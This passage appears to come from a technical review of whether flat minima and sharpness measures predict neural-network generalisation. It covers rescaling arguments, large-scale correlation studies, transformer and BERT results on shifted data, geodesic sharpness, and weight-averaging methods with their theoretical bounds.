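Many real networks can be rescaled in the same way. A rectified linear unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the effect. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer of such units, this rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero.

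Dinh and colleagues interpret the 1997 definition of flatness as the volume of the flat region, and this measure fails in a different way. In the two-weight model, the points with nearly minimal loss form a strip along the curve uv = 1. The strip gets thinner as u grows, but its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same holds for every minimum of their one-hidden-layer network with non-zero weights in both layers, so by this measure all of those minima are equally flat.

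Rescaling u and v can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, which refutes the claim that a model must be flat to generalise. But rescaling cannot bring the largest eigenvalue below 4, so it leaves open the weaker claim that the flattest models generalise well. Weight normalisation, a common way of writing a layer's weights as a length times a direction, is a problem for the weaker claim too. The direction comes from a vector whose length has no effect on the function. Making that vector 10 times longer reduces the curvature with respect to it by a factor of 100, so even a poor model can look flat in those weights.

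Neither argument shows that ordinary training produces such misleading weights. Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima that generalised well in earlier experiments tended to be flatter. But *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) later reported that, even without deliberate rescaling, some networks generalised better than others despite having 30 times their Hessian-based sharpness.

### Perturbing weights in proportion to their size

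Adaptive sharpness avoids the rescaling problem by limiting the relative change in each weight instead of the absolute change. In the two-weight model, replace u with u(1 + a) and v with v(1 + b), where a and b are small. At any minimum, uv = 1, so the loss becomes

((1 + a)(1 + b) − 1)².

Neither u nor v appears in this expression, so adaptive sharpness is the same at both points. The trace of the Hessian is also the same at both points once each entry is multiplied by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. The diagonal entries 2v² and 2u² both become 2u²v², so the rescaled trace is 4(uv)², which is 4 at u = v = 1 and also at u = 10, v = 0.1.

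Sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Tripling every output makes the model more confident but changes no predictions, because the largest output stays the largest. For example, a two-class model may have a loss of ln(1 + e^(−z)) on a correctly classified example, where z is the margin by which the right class's output exceeds the wrong one's. If z is 2, reducing the last layer's weights by 10% lowers it to 1.8 and raises the loss by 0.026. After the outputs are tripled, the same 10% reduction lowers z from 6 to 5.4 and raises the loss by only 0.002. The model appears about 13 times flatter, although its accuracy has not changed.

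Adaptive sharpness also accounts only for changes in the scale of weights, not for every way of rewriting a model. Even a measure that accounted for all of them might not predict generalisation. On synthetic tasks, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* finds both sharp and flat models that generalise perfectly. It takes experiments to tell whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy among ordinary trained networks.

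### Seven settings, three values each

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 measures on a much larger pool of more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied seven training settings: batch size, dropout (the share of units that training randomly switches off), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser. Each setting had three values, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained one network per combination on CIFAR-10, repeated this five times, and also ran it once on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

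They trained the networks to roughly the same low training loss and discarded those that did not reach it. Otherwise, a measure could have predicted test accuracy just by tracking how well each network fitted its training data. Nearly all the networks had a training accuracy above 99%, so the generalisation gap was close to the test error.

Kendall's tau over the whole pool can be high for a measure that tracks only one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that detected depth perfectly and was otherwise random would reach a tau of 0.362. They therefore also compute tau within each group of three networks that differ in only one setting, average these values for each setting, and then average over the seven settings. The result, which they call Ψ, is only 0.11 for the same measure.

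For sharpness, they find the largest perturbation that keeps training error at or below 10% and take its reciprocal, so a network that tolerates only small perturbations gets a high score. A positive correlation means that sharper networks had larger gaps. These are the CIFAR-10 results for four versions, with three of the seven settings:

| Perturbation | Dropout | Depth | Width | Ψ, all seven settings | Tau, whole pool |
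|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, scaled by weight size | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Worst case, unscaled | −0.33 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Random, unscaled | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Random, scaled by weight size | −0.22 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The best version, an early form of adaptive sharpness, had a positive correlation for every setting. If there are no ties, its Ψ of 0.52 means that it correctly ordered about 76% of pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Most of the alternatives did worse. The number of parameters scored −0.15. A well-known measure based on the layers' largest singular values scored −0.43, so it tended to rank networks backwards. Scaling by weight size improved the worst-case version but slightly lowered Ψ for random perturbations, so the rescaling argument alone is not enough to determine which predictor is better.

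For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also added random noise to the true gap and ranked the networks by the result. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points gives a Ψ of 0.49, slightly below the best sharpness measure. That is about the standard error from testing a network with 85% accuracy on 320 held-out images. Over the whole pool, the same noisy gap has a tau of 0.71, compared with 0.48 for sharpness. Noise of 5 points, which corresponds to about 50 images, gives a tau of 0.44. Sharpness therefore ranked these networks about as well as a very small held-out set would have. A developer with a normal test set of 10,000 images would have no practical reason to prefer sharpness, which is mainly of interest as a possible explanation of generalisation.

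As a partial check on that explanation, the team measured how much sharpness helps to predict which of two networks has the larger gap when some of their settings are already known. With the least favourable choice of up to two known settings, the best sharpness measure removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty. This was among the highest results for any measure, but the gap itself, with 2 points of noise added, removed 16%. Other settings could still affect both sharpness and the gap, so the test does not establish that flatness causes good generalisation.

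### Good averages, complete failures

Averages such as Ψ can hide settings where a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst result across settings. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size, using ten random seeds for each.

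Each test compares two combinations that differ in one respect, for example depth 3 and depth 4 with everything else equal. Ten seeds on each side give 100 pairs of networks. If G and G′ are the gaps of the two networks in a pair, and C and C′ are their values on the measure, then

sign-error = ½ · mean of [1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)],

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Without ties, this is the share of pairs for which the measure predicts the wrong direction. It is 0 for a perfect measure, 0.5 on average for a coin toss and 1 for a measure that is always wrong. The team gives less weight to pairs with similar gaps and drops those whose difference could easily be noise in the test set.

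Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures and found that every one had a worst-case sign-error of 1, meaning that in at least one comparison it predicted the wrong direction for every pair that counted. An average can hide this failure. If a measure has a sign-error of 0.1 in nine comparisons and 1 in a tenth, its average is 0.19, which corresponds to a respectable Kendall's tau of 0.62.

The failures of the flatness measures were partly systematic. One measure based on random perturbations scaled by weight size did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 blocks of layers but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all of its depth failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. The effect of width was hard to predict with any measure, mainly because width hardly affected the gap. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained after the team removed those dominated by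 noise. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but the flatness measures did so partly because their formula divides by the square root of the number of training examples. A network that tolerates the same perturbation therefore gets half the score if its training set is four times as large.

Rejecting a measure for one failure among so many comparisons is a severe standard. It suits a theory that claims to explain generalisation, but someone choosing a model might accept a measure that works 90% of the time. On SVHN alone, many measures came close to that, with a low sign-error in at least 90% of comparisons. Flatness measures based on random perturbations also did fairly well on average, as they had for Jiang and colleagues. But on CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found high correlations.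 Dziugaite and colleagues point to differences between the two pools of networks, such as dropout, which most of the earlier networks used and none of theirs did.

The study also measured flatness only with random perturbations, not worst-case ones, so it did not test worst-case adaptive sharpness, the measure that did best for Jiang and colleagues. The result is strong evidence that averages hide failures, but it doesn't show how often that measure fails.

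### From unshifted to shifted data

Without a shift, sharper networks tended to have larger generalisation gaps in some controlled pools, especially when the sharpness measure used worst-case perturbations scaled by weight size. The link was moderate and depended on the training settings. These experiments do not show whether sharpness predicts OOD accuracy, because every test set came from the same distribution as the training data.

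Suppose sharpness has a correlation of −0.5 with ID accuracy and is related to OOD accuracy only through ID accuracy. If all the relations are linear, the correlation between sharpness and OOD accuracy is −0.5 times the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. On a shift where ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.9, the result is −0.45. Flatter models then tend to do better on the shifted data, but measuring sharpness doesn't help a developer who already knows the models' ID accuracy. On a shift where ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of −0.6, the result is 0.3, and sharper models tend to do better. The correlation between sharpness and ID accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether flatter or sharper models will do better on shifted data.

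Sharpness might also have a direct link to OOD accuracy, as the argument about a slightly shifted loss surface suggests. To detect such a link, a study has to measure accuracy on shifted data and check whether sharpness still helps predict it among models with similar ID accuracy. It also has to include models like those people choose between in practice, which often differ in both pretraining and augmentation. Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues trained small convolutional networks from scratch and left out data augmentation because it often kept networks from reaching the required training loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues included pretrained transformers and shifted test sets in their 2023 study, and Nakai and colleagues extended the design of Jiang and colleagues to shifted data in 2026.

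## Sharpness of transformers on shifted data

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues carried out the main test of sharpness on transformers, and their test sets included shifted data. They studied image classifiers and BERT, a language model that is small by current standards. They tested the strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with error, and the weak one, that the flattest models generalise well. They concluded that their results supported neither. In several groups of models, the flatter ones did worse on shifted data.

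### Searching for the worst small change

Their main measure is worst-case adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change by at most a fraction ρ of its own size. With ρ = 0.002, a weight of 0.5 can move by up to 0.001. For the ImageNet models, the team took 2,048 training images without augmentation and split them into eight batches of 256. For each batch B, they searched for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and then averaged the rises:

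S = mean over B of max over |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| of [L_B(w + δ) − L_B(w)].

They used a form of gradient ascent called Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. With a badly chosen fixed step, the search could miss the worst change in some models and make them look flatter than they are.

The team computed sharpness with and without logit normalisation, which divides a model's class scores for each input by their standard deviation. Without it, a model can look flatter just because its outputs are larger.

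The comparison covered only models with the same architecture and training set, though training methods, such as augmentation, could vary. The argument for flatness concerns shifts in a single loss surface, and changing the architecture or training set gives a different surface. This restriction makes the test of the hypothesis fairer than one using networks of different depths and widths, but the results are little help in choosing between architectures.

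### Two pools of image models

The first pool contains 56 ViT-B/16 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from random weights. They differ in augmentation, weight decay, learning rate and whether training randomly switched off units and layers. Their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%. The second pool contains a CLIP model and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.

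The shifted test sets include ImageNet-R (artistic renderings of the classes), ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-A (photographs that standard networks often misclassify). The table gives Kendall's tau between sharpness and test error, so a positive value means flatter models tended to have lower error. The worst-case columns use ρ = 0.002, and the average-case columns use the smallest radius tested in each pool.

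| Pool and test set | Worst case, normalised | Worst case | Average case, normalised | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.46 | −0.55 |
| From scratch, ImageNet-R | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.38 | −0.40 |
| From scratch, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| From scratch, ImageNet-A | −0.07 | −0.41 | 0.31 | −0.57 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
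| CLIP, ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.36 | −0.62 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-Sketch | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

If sharpness and error were unrelated, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 in the first pool and 0.08 in the second. So the values near 0.1 could be noise, but those above 0.3 or below −0.3 almost certainly are not.

In the first pool, models with lower average-case sharpness do better on all four test sets if the logits are normalised, but worse on all four if they are not. The normalised average-case results are the study's best evidence for the flatness hypothesis, but the main text concentrates on worst-case sharpness and gives them little weight. By that measure, the flattest models also had low error on ImageNet. On each of the clearly shifted test sets, however, Andriushchenko and colleagues found models with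 low sharpness and higher error, which counts against the weak hypothesis on those sets.

Normalised worst-case sharpness mostly reflected whether networks were trained with dropped units and layers. It split the networks into two clusters on this basis, but the clusters did not differ clearly in error. Within each cluster, networks with more weight decay fairly consistently had lower error on shifted data, but sharpness did not reflect this difference.

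Pretraining caused a similar problem. The team repeated the test on 54 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and normalised worst-case sharpness had a tau of −0.48 with ImageNet error. The pretrained networks generalised better than those in the first pool but had much higher worst-case sharpness, so someone choosing the flattest network from the combined pool would tend to reject them.

For the CLIP models, sharpness is only weakly related to error on ImageNet, but flatter models do worse on the three shifted test sets in every column. A tau of −0.58 means that the flatter model of a pair has the lower error only about 21% of the time. Given the weak relation between sharpness and ID accuracy in this pool, the relation between sharpness and OOD accuracy cannot come mainly through ID accuracy. Sharpness seems to carry extra information here, but with the opposite sign to that expected under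 the flatness hypothesis. This pattern depends on the measure, however. At the largest radius, normalised average-case sharpness had a tau of 0.26 on ImageNet-R and 0.23 on ImageNet-A.

### Fifty BERT models with the same in-distribution accuracy

For the language experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues randomly picked 50 of the 100 classifiers that McCoy and colleagues had made by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The fine-tuning runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

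The shifted data came from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. For example, every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" appears in "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", but the first sentence does not follow from the second. A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other gets such pairs wrong. On the part of HANS that tests this cue, the 50 models had error rates from about 45% to 95%, although their accuracies on MNLI were nearly equal. HANS has only two possible answers, so a model with 95% error does far worse than guessing.

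At the radius the paper highlights, the correlation (tau) between worst-case sharpness and error was 0.04 on MNLI and between −0.07 and −0.24 on the three parts of HANS, even though the models differed greatly on HANS.

Average-case sharpness distinguished the models better, but on the shared-words part of HANS the sharper models tended to generalise better, the opposite of the expected relationship. Without normalisation, tau was −0.31, −0.58 and −0.16 at three increasing radii. The middle value is about six standard deviations from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even though the team tried many combinations. Andriushchenko and colleagues' conclusion that sharpness is not useful for distinguishing these models is right for worst-case sharpness but too strong for average-case sharpness. Still, a developer would have had to know in advance to prefer the sharper models, and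 on another part of HANS the average-case correlations were positive, up to 0.24.

ID accuracy can also be a poor way to rank models in the BERT pool by OOD accuracy. Two runs of the same training procedure can score equally well on MNLI but differ by 50 percentage points on HANS, so MNLI accuracy does not show which models rely on the shared-words cue.

### Correlations that disappear when groups are pooled

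Earlier studies found more encouraging results on small convolutional networks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the difference: the switch to transformers, the much larger datasets, and the distance from a minimum of the loss. Distance from a minimum could matter because developers of ImageNet models usually stop training before the training error reaches zero, and worst-case sharpness then mostly reflects the loss's slope rather than its curvature.

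To check these explanations, they trained 200 ResNet-18s (a standard convolutional network) and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, the augmentation, the use of mixup (training on blends of two images) and the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the highest loss among nearby weights. For shifted data, they used the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C.

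Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter networks clearly had lower error on CIFAR-10. Across all the ResNets, the relation was weak or reversed. These are the pooled values of tau for worst-case adaptive sharpness at the smallest radius tested:

| Networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, normalised | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ResNets, not normalised | −0.36 | −0.42 |
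| Vision transformers, normalised | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Vision transformers, not normalised | −0.68 | −0.63 |

Pooling can reverse a correlation. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 6%, 7% and 8%, and three trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 3%, 4% and 5%. Within each group, tau is 1. Of the 15 pairs in the pool, the 6 within a group agree with the flatness hypothesis and the 9 across groups contradict it, so tau is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. Developers usually have to choose between networks trained in different ways, so the pooled correlation is more relevant.

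*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* gives evidence that real networks can behave like this example. In its large-scale experiments, weight decay, augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, which sometimes coincided with better generalisation and robustness.

The vision transformers did worse than the ResNets. Within groups, sharpness had no consistent relation to error, and networks whose sharpness differed by a factor of ten could have the same error. For the pooled transformers, 47 of the 48 combinations of definition and radius tested had a negative tau on CIFAR-10-C. For the ResNets, the sign of tau could depend on the radius. Tau for worst-case adaptive sharpness without normalisation went from −0.42 at the smallest radius to 0.24 at the largest. Tau for ordinary sharpness, which does not scale changes by weight size, was positive at every radius but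 never above 0.24. The type of network therefore accounts for some of the difference from earlier studies, but sharpness did not rank the whole pool well even for convolutional networks near a minimum on a small dataset.

### The learning rate as a common cause

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that sharpness mainly tracks training settings, particularly the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In plain gradient descent, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ in a direction with curvature λ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, so training can settle where the curvature is up to 200 with a learning rate of 0.01, but only up to 20 with a rate of 0.1. Larger learning rates therefore favour flatter minima. This argument applies to ordinary sharpness, while the evidence for adaptive sharpness is empirical. Higher learning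 rates went with lower adaptive sharpness in both CIFAR-10 pools and among the CLIP models.

Whether a high learning rate helps depends on where training starts. When training starts from random weights, a high learning rate often improves generalisation, so flatter models can do better. Fine-tuning starts from features that CLIP learned from a much larger and more varied dataset than ImageNet, and these features work well on shifted data. A high learning rate changes them more, which can greatly reduce accuracy on shifted data while leaving ImageNet accuracy largely intact. The fine-tuned models that look flattest would then be the ones that have lost most of what CLIP had learned.

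The team presents this explanation of the CLIP results as a hypothesis. It is plausible, and higher learning rates did go with higher error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. But the CLIP models differed in several settings at once and did not form clear groups, so the study does not show whether sharpness still predicts OOD error among models with the same learning rate. A direct test would be to fine-tune many models at each of a few learning rates and compute the correlation between sharpness and OOD error at each rate.

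The learning rate cannot explain the BERT results either, because all the BERT runs used the same one. Something that varies with the random seed must link average-case sharpness to errors on HANS, but the study does not identify it.

### The right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough that they could work out which measure of sharpness should predict generalisation. Such a network predicts Σ βᵢxᵢ from inputs xᵢ, where each coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ is the product of two weights. As in the earlier two-weight model, only the products affect the prediction, so a sensible measure of sharpness should depend only on β.

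Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and the network fits the training data exactly. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian then has a separate block for each pair of weights:

[ vᵢ²  uᵢvᵢ ; uᵢvᵢ  uᵢ² ].

If we scale the perturbation of uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and that of vᵢ by √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|), both diagonal entries become |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|, and the block's eigenvalues become 0 and 2|βᵢ|. Average-case sharpness depends on the trace, so it is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, which is the L1 norm of β. Worst-case sharpness depends on the largest eigenvalue, so it is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|.

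Average-case and worst-case sharpness can rank two solutions in opposite orders. The coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) have an L1 norm of 3 and a largest coefficient of 3, while (1, 1, 1, 1) have an L1 norm of 4 and a largest coefficient of 1. The first solution is therefore flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst case. A small L1 norm is a good sign when only a few inputs affect the outcome, but a small largest coefficient is the better guide when all inputs contribute about equally. Users cannot tell from the definitions which case applies to their problem.

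The formulas are only approximate when there are fewer training examples than inputs, because the inputs then cannot be exactly uncorrelated. The team therefore trained 200 such networks on a problem with 200 inputs where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The rescaled trace closely matched the L1 norm and had a tau of about 0.8 with test loss, while the rescaled largest eigenvalue could even be negatively correlated with test loss. A well-chosen measure can therefore work very well when researchers understand the data, but nobody has a comparable analysis of a vision transformer on ImageNet.

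### A better measure for attention

The most developed defence of sharpness is that the 2023 study measured it in a way that does not suit transformers. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point to the attention mechanism, which controls how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies a query matrix G by the transpose of a key matrix H, and only the product GHᵀ affects the output. For any invertible matrix A, replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ leaves this product unchanged. Andriushchenko and colleagues had checked that adaptive sharpness does not change under simple rescaling, where A multiplies everything by one number, but A can also mix the columns.

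Suppose one row of G is (1, 0) and one row of H is (0, 1), so their dot product is 0. If each weight can change by at most 1% of its size, the zeros cannot change and the product stays at 0. Rotating both rows by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their product is still 0, but changes of 1% can now raise it to 0.02. The two versions compute the same function but have different adaptive sharpness. In an attention layer with four square matrices of equal size, symmetries of this kind make half of the weights redundant.

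da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point. They measure the length of a change in a way that the symmetries do not affect, and follow geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in the resulting curved space. Their geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a given distance. Since exact geodesics for attention layers are not available, they use a second-order approximation. They tried two ways of measuring length, and report Kendall's tau with the generalisation gap:

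| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |

Geodesic sharpness is clearly more informative in all three cases, which supports the argument about symmetries. But on ImageNet the sharpest models have the smallest gaps, while on MNLI the flattest do. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure's use for prediction until someone can explain the change of sign. They also used no shifted data, so the measure is still untested as a predictor of OOD accuracy.

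A model that fits its training images more closely can have a larger generalisation gap and also look flatter because its outputs are more confident. This would produce a negative correlation between sharpness and the gap on ImageNet even if flatness did no harm. The two teams' results for adaptive sharpness also differ on the same 72 CLIP models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a tau of 0.04 or 0.20 between worst-case sharpness and ImageNet error, and their results changed little when they used the gap instead. One possible reason is that da Silva and colleagues limit the overall length of the weight change, not the change to each weight separately.

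*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) develops the same idea in theory. It defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian after removing the symmetries, and proves that this trace equals the average squared gradient of the model's outputs when the model fits its training data exactly. This gives the measure a clear meaning, but does not establish whether flatness should correlate positively or negatively with generalisation on shifted data.

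### Other replies, and the evidence from language models

Sharpness averaged over a whole network may also hide the layers that matter. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) studied blended models whose weights are (1 − α) times those of an original CLIP model plus α times those of a fine-tuned one. Some blends beat both models on shifted data. Across nine fine-tuned models, those with lower overall sharpness again did worse on ImageNet-A. In the cases where blending succeeded, OOD accuracy began to fall at about the blend where at least one layer's sharpness was close to zero. However, the layer-by-layer evidence covers only four models, and the method computes sharpness from labelled ImageNet-A images, so it is not a source-only score.

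*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that augmentation helps because it leads to flatter minima. In its theory, augmentations that densely cover the neighbourhood of each image lead to broad flat regions in weight space, which tightens a bound on error under a shift. Experiments on corrupted images, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style agreed with the theory. This conflicts with the finding that augmentation often produces sharper minima, unless the difference comes from the sharpness measures or types of augmentation used. The result also doesn't show that developers can use sharpness to choose between models trained by different methods, since a training method can improve both flatness and robustness even if sharpness ranks such models poorly.

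There is a reason to distrust low sharpness in language models. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) examines why SAM helps with images but does poorly in language modelling. Training can reduce sharpness by changing either the statistics of the output scores or the shape of the function the model computes. The two contributed fairly evenly in the vision experiments, but the output scores dominated in language modelling. The paper proposes a version of SAM that acts more on the function's shape. If the same applies to models trained without SAM, differences in raw sharpness between language models may largely reflect their output scores. Output scores also affected the comparison of ImageNet transformers, where logit normalisation reversed the average-case result.

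Theory still gives some support to the idea that flat transformers can generalise. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) considers functions of yes-or-no inputs that are sums of a few simple terms, each depending on a few inputs. It shows that transformers can implement such functions at flat minima, and uses this to derive a generalisation bound. The result establishes that good flat solutions exist, but not that the flatter of two trained models will do better, particularly after a shift.

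Few studies directly test whether sharpness can rank language models by OOD accuracy. Most of this work from 2025 and 2026 concerns unshifted data, training methods or theory, and the BERT classifiers are still the main evidence. They are small and differ only in their random seed, so they provide little evidence of how sharpness would rank large generative models with different training data and fine-tuning.

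## Flat minima and domain shift

In domain generalisation, developers train a model on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a domain it has never seen. In 2021, a training method designed to find flat minima beat the best earlier results on five image benchmarks for domain generalisation. In 2026, Nakai and colleagues found that on two of those benchmarks, PACS and VLCS, sharper models tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. The two findings need not conflict, because the 2021 result is about how to train a model and the 2026 result is about how to rank models after training.

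### Averaging weights during training

DomainBed is a standard test suite for domain generalisation. Its creators found that plain training, which minimises the average loss over all the training domains, did about as well as methods designed for the task. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) argues that plain training stops at the edge of a flat region and that a point nearer the centre would do better on a new domain.

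Cha and colleagues' method, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), does not change the training updates. It records the weights after every update and returns their average. An older version, SWA, records the weights only once every few epochs and usually averages fewer than ten sets. Cha and colleagues considered this too few for a network with 23 million weights, especially because DomainBed runs are short.

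SWAD uses the loss on held-out source data to decide which weights to average. It starts at the first update whose loss the next few updates fail to improve on. It stops once the loss has stayed above that starting value, by a set factor, for several updates in a row, which keeps overfitted weights out of the average. These are the accuracies on the unseen domain, averaged over the choices of which domain to leave out:

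| Dataset | Plain training | Best earlier method | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.6% | 88.1% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 66.5% | 68.7% | 70.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 43.6% | 46.5% |
| Average | 63.3% | 65.3% | 66.9% |

SWAD found flatter minima than plain training, SWA or SAM in a test on PACS models. Moving the weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions raised the loss less, on average, for SWAD's solutions than for those of the other methods, on both the training domains and the unseen one.

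Cha and colleagues also compared SWAD with other methods. Mixup and CutMix, which improve accuracy by combining pairs of training images rather than by seeking flatness, did not help on unseen domains. SAM and SWA helped on both familiar and unseen domains. This is better evidence that flatness helps than SWAD's gains are, because the two methods reach flat minima in quite different ways.

### What the bounds guarantee

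Cha and colleagues support their method with a theorem. For a loss between 0 and 1, it says that with high probability

OOD loss < highest training loss within distance γ of the weights + ½ · average divergence + confidence term.

A flat minimum keeps the bound's first term low. The divergence between a training domain and the new one is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so half the divergence lies between 0 and 1. Photographs and sketches are so easy to tell apart that half their divergence must be close to 1, and the bound then allows almost any loss even when the first term is low.

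The confidence term is larger still, because it grows with the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the space of possible weights. With 23 million weights and 10,000 training images (roughly the size of PACS), the term is at least √(23,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 48, even if the weight space is only 2.7 times as wide as γ. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the networks in the table, though it does give a reason to look for flat minima. It also assumes that the same rule assigns labels in every domain.

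Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that flatness does not affect the divergence term in flatness-based bounds, so these bounds leave the OOD error uncontrolled. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, try to address this problem by linking sharpness to how well a model tolerates changes in its inputs.

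They divide the space of all possible examples into K cells and write ε for the most that the model's loss can vary within a cell. A shift that moves examples only within their cells changes the loss by at most ε. With n source examples, n shifted examples and a loss between 0 and 1, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

OOD loss ≤ training loss + d + 2ε + 3 · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n).

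Here d is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the cell's share of the source examples and its share of the shifted ones. If three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the source examples and 40%, 30% and 30% of the shifted ones, then d = 0.2. With a training loss of 0.05, ε = 0.05, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.45.

That guarantee would be useful, but three cells could hardly cover all possible images and still keep the loss within 0.05 in each. Smaller cells reduce ε but increase the last term, which is already 1.12 with 1,000 cells. A shift from photographs to sketches would also move most examples into different cells, so d can approach 2 no matter how flat the minimum is.

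Sharpness enters the bound through ε. Zou and colleagues measure it as

κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H),

the squared length of the weights times the trace of the Hessian. Doubling a layer's weights while halving its inputs leaves κ unchanged, so it avoids one of the rescaling problems that Dinh and colleagues raised. The main theorem shows that ε is at most a multiple of κ plus a constant, so a flatter minimum gives a lower bound on the OOD loss.

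The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. It requires a convex loss, curvature that changes smoothly within each cell, and inputs that all have the same Euclidean norm. In each cell, the training example with the highest loss must also lie close to a point where the loss reaches its minimum for that cell. Even then, the result holds only with some probability over the random hidden weights. For inputs with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and a squared norm of 3,072, the theorem's formula gives a probability of only about 0.2. The probability is higher for inputs with larger norms.

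So the theorem does not cover a ResNet-50 whose layers are all trained. It also does not prove that the flatter of two models will do better, because it only limits how high the loss can be. The flatter model might have a bound of 0.4 and a true loss of 0.3, while the sharper model has a bound of 0.6 and a true loss of 0.2. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on sharpness is not exact.

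Zou and colleagues also use the example of ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights. The sharpness κ falls roughly in proportion to 1/λ when λ is large, so they conclude that a larger penalty gives a flatter minimum and a smaller OOD generalisation gap. But a huge penalty pushes all the weights towards zero, so the model predicts almost the same value for every input. The minimum is then very flat and the gap is small, but the predictions are useless on any data. The bound accounts for this because it includes the training loss, but a correlation between sharpness and the gap does not.

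### Is flatness the reason SWAD works?

Ramé and colleagues propose that averaging weights works for the same reason as averaging the predictions of several models, because their individual errors partly cancel out. When the averaged networks are close together in weight space, the two kinds of averaging give nearly the same outputs. For k networks and a squared-error loss, the expected error on shifted data is then approximately

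bias² + variance/k + (1 − 1/k) · covariance.

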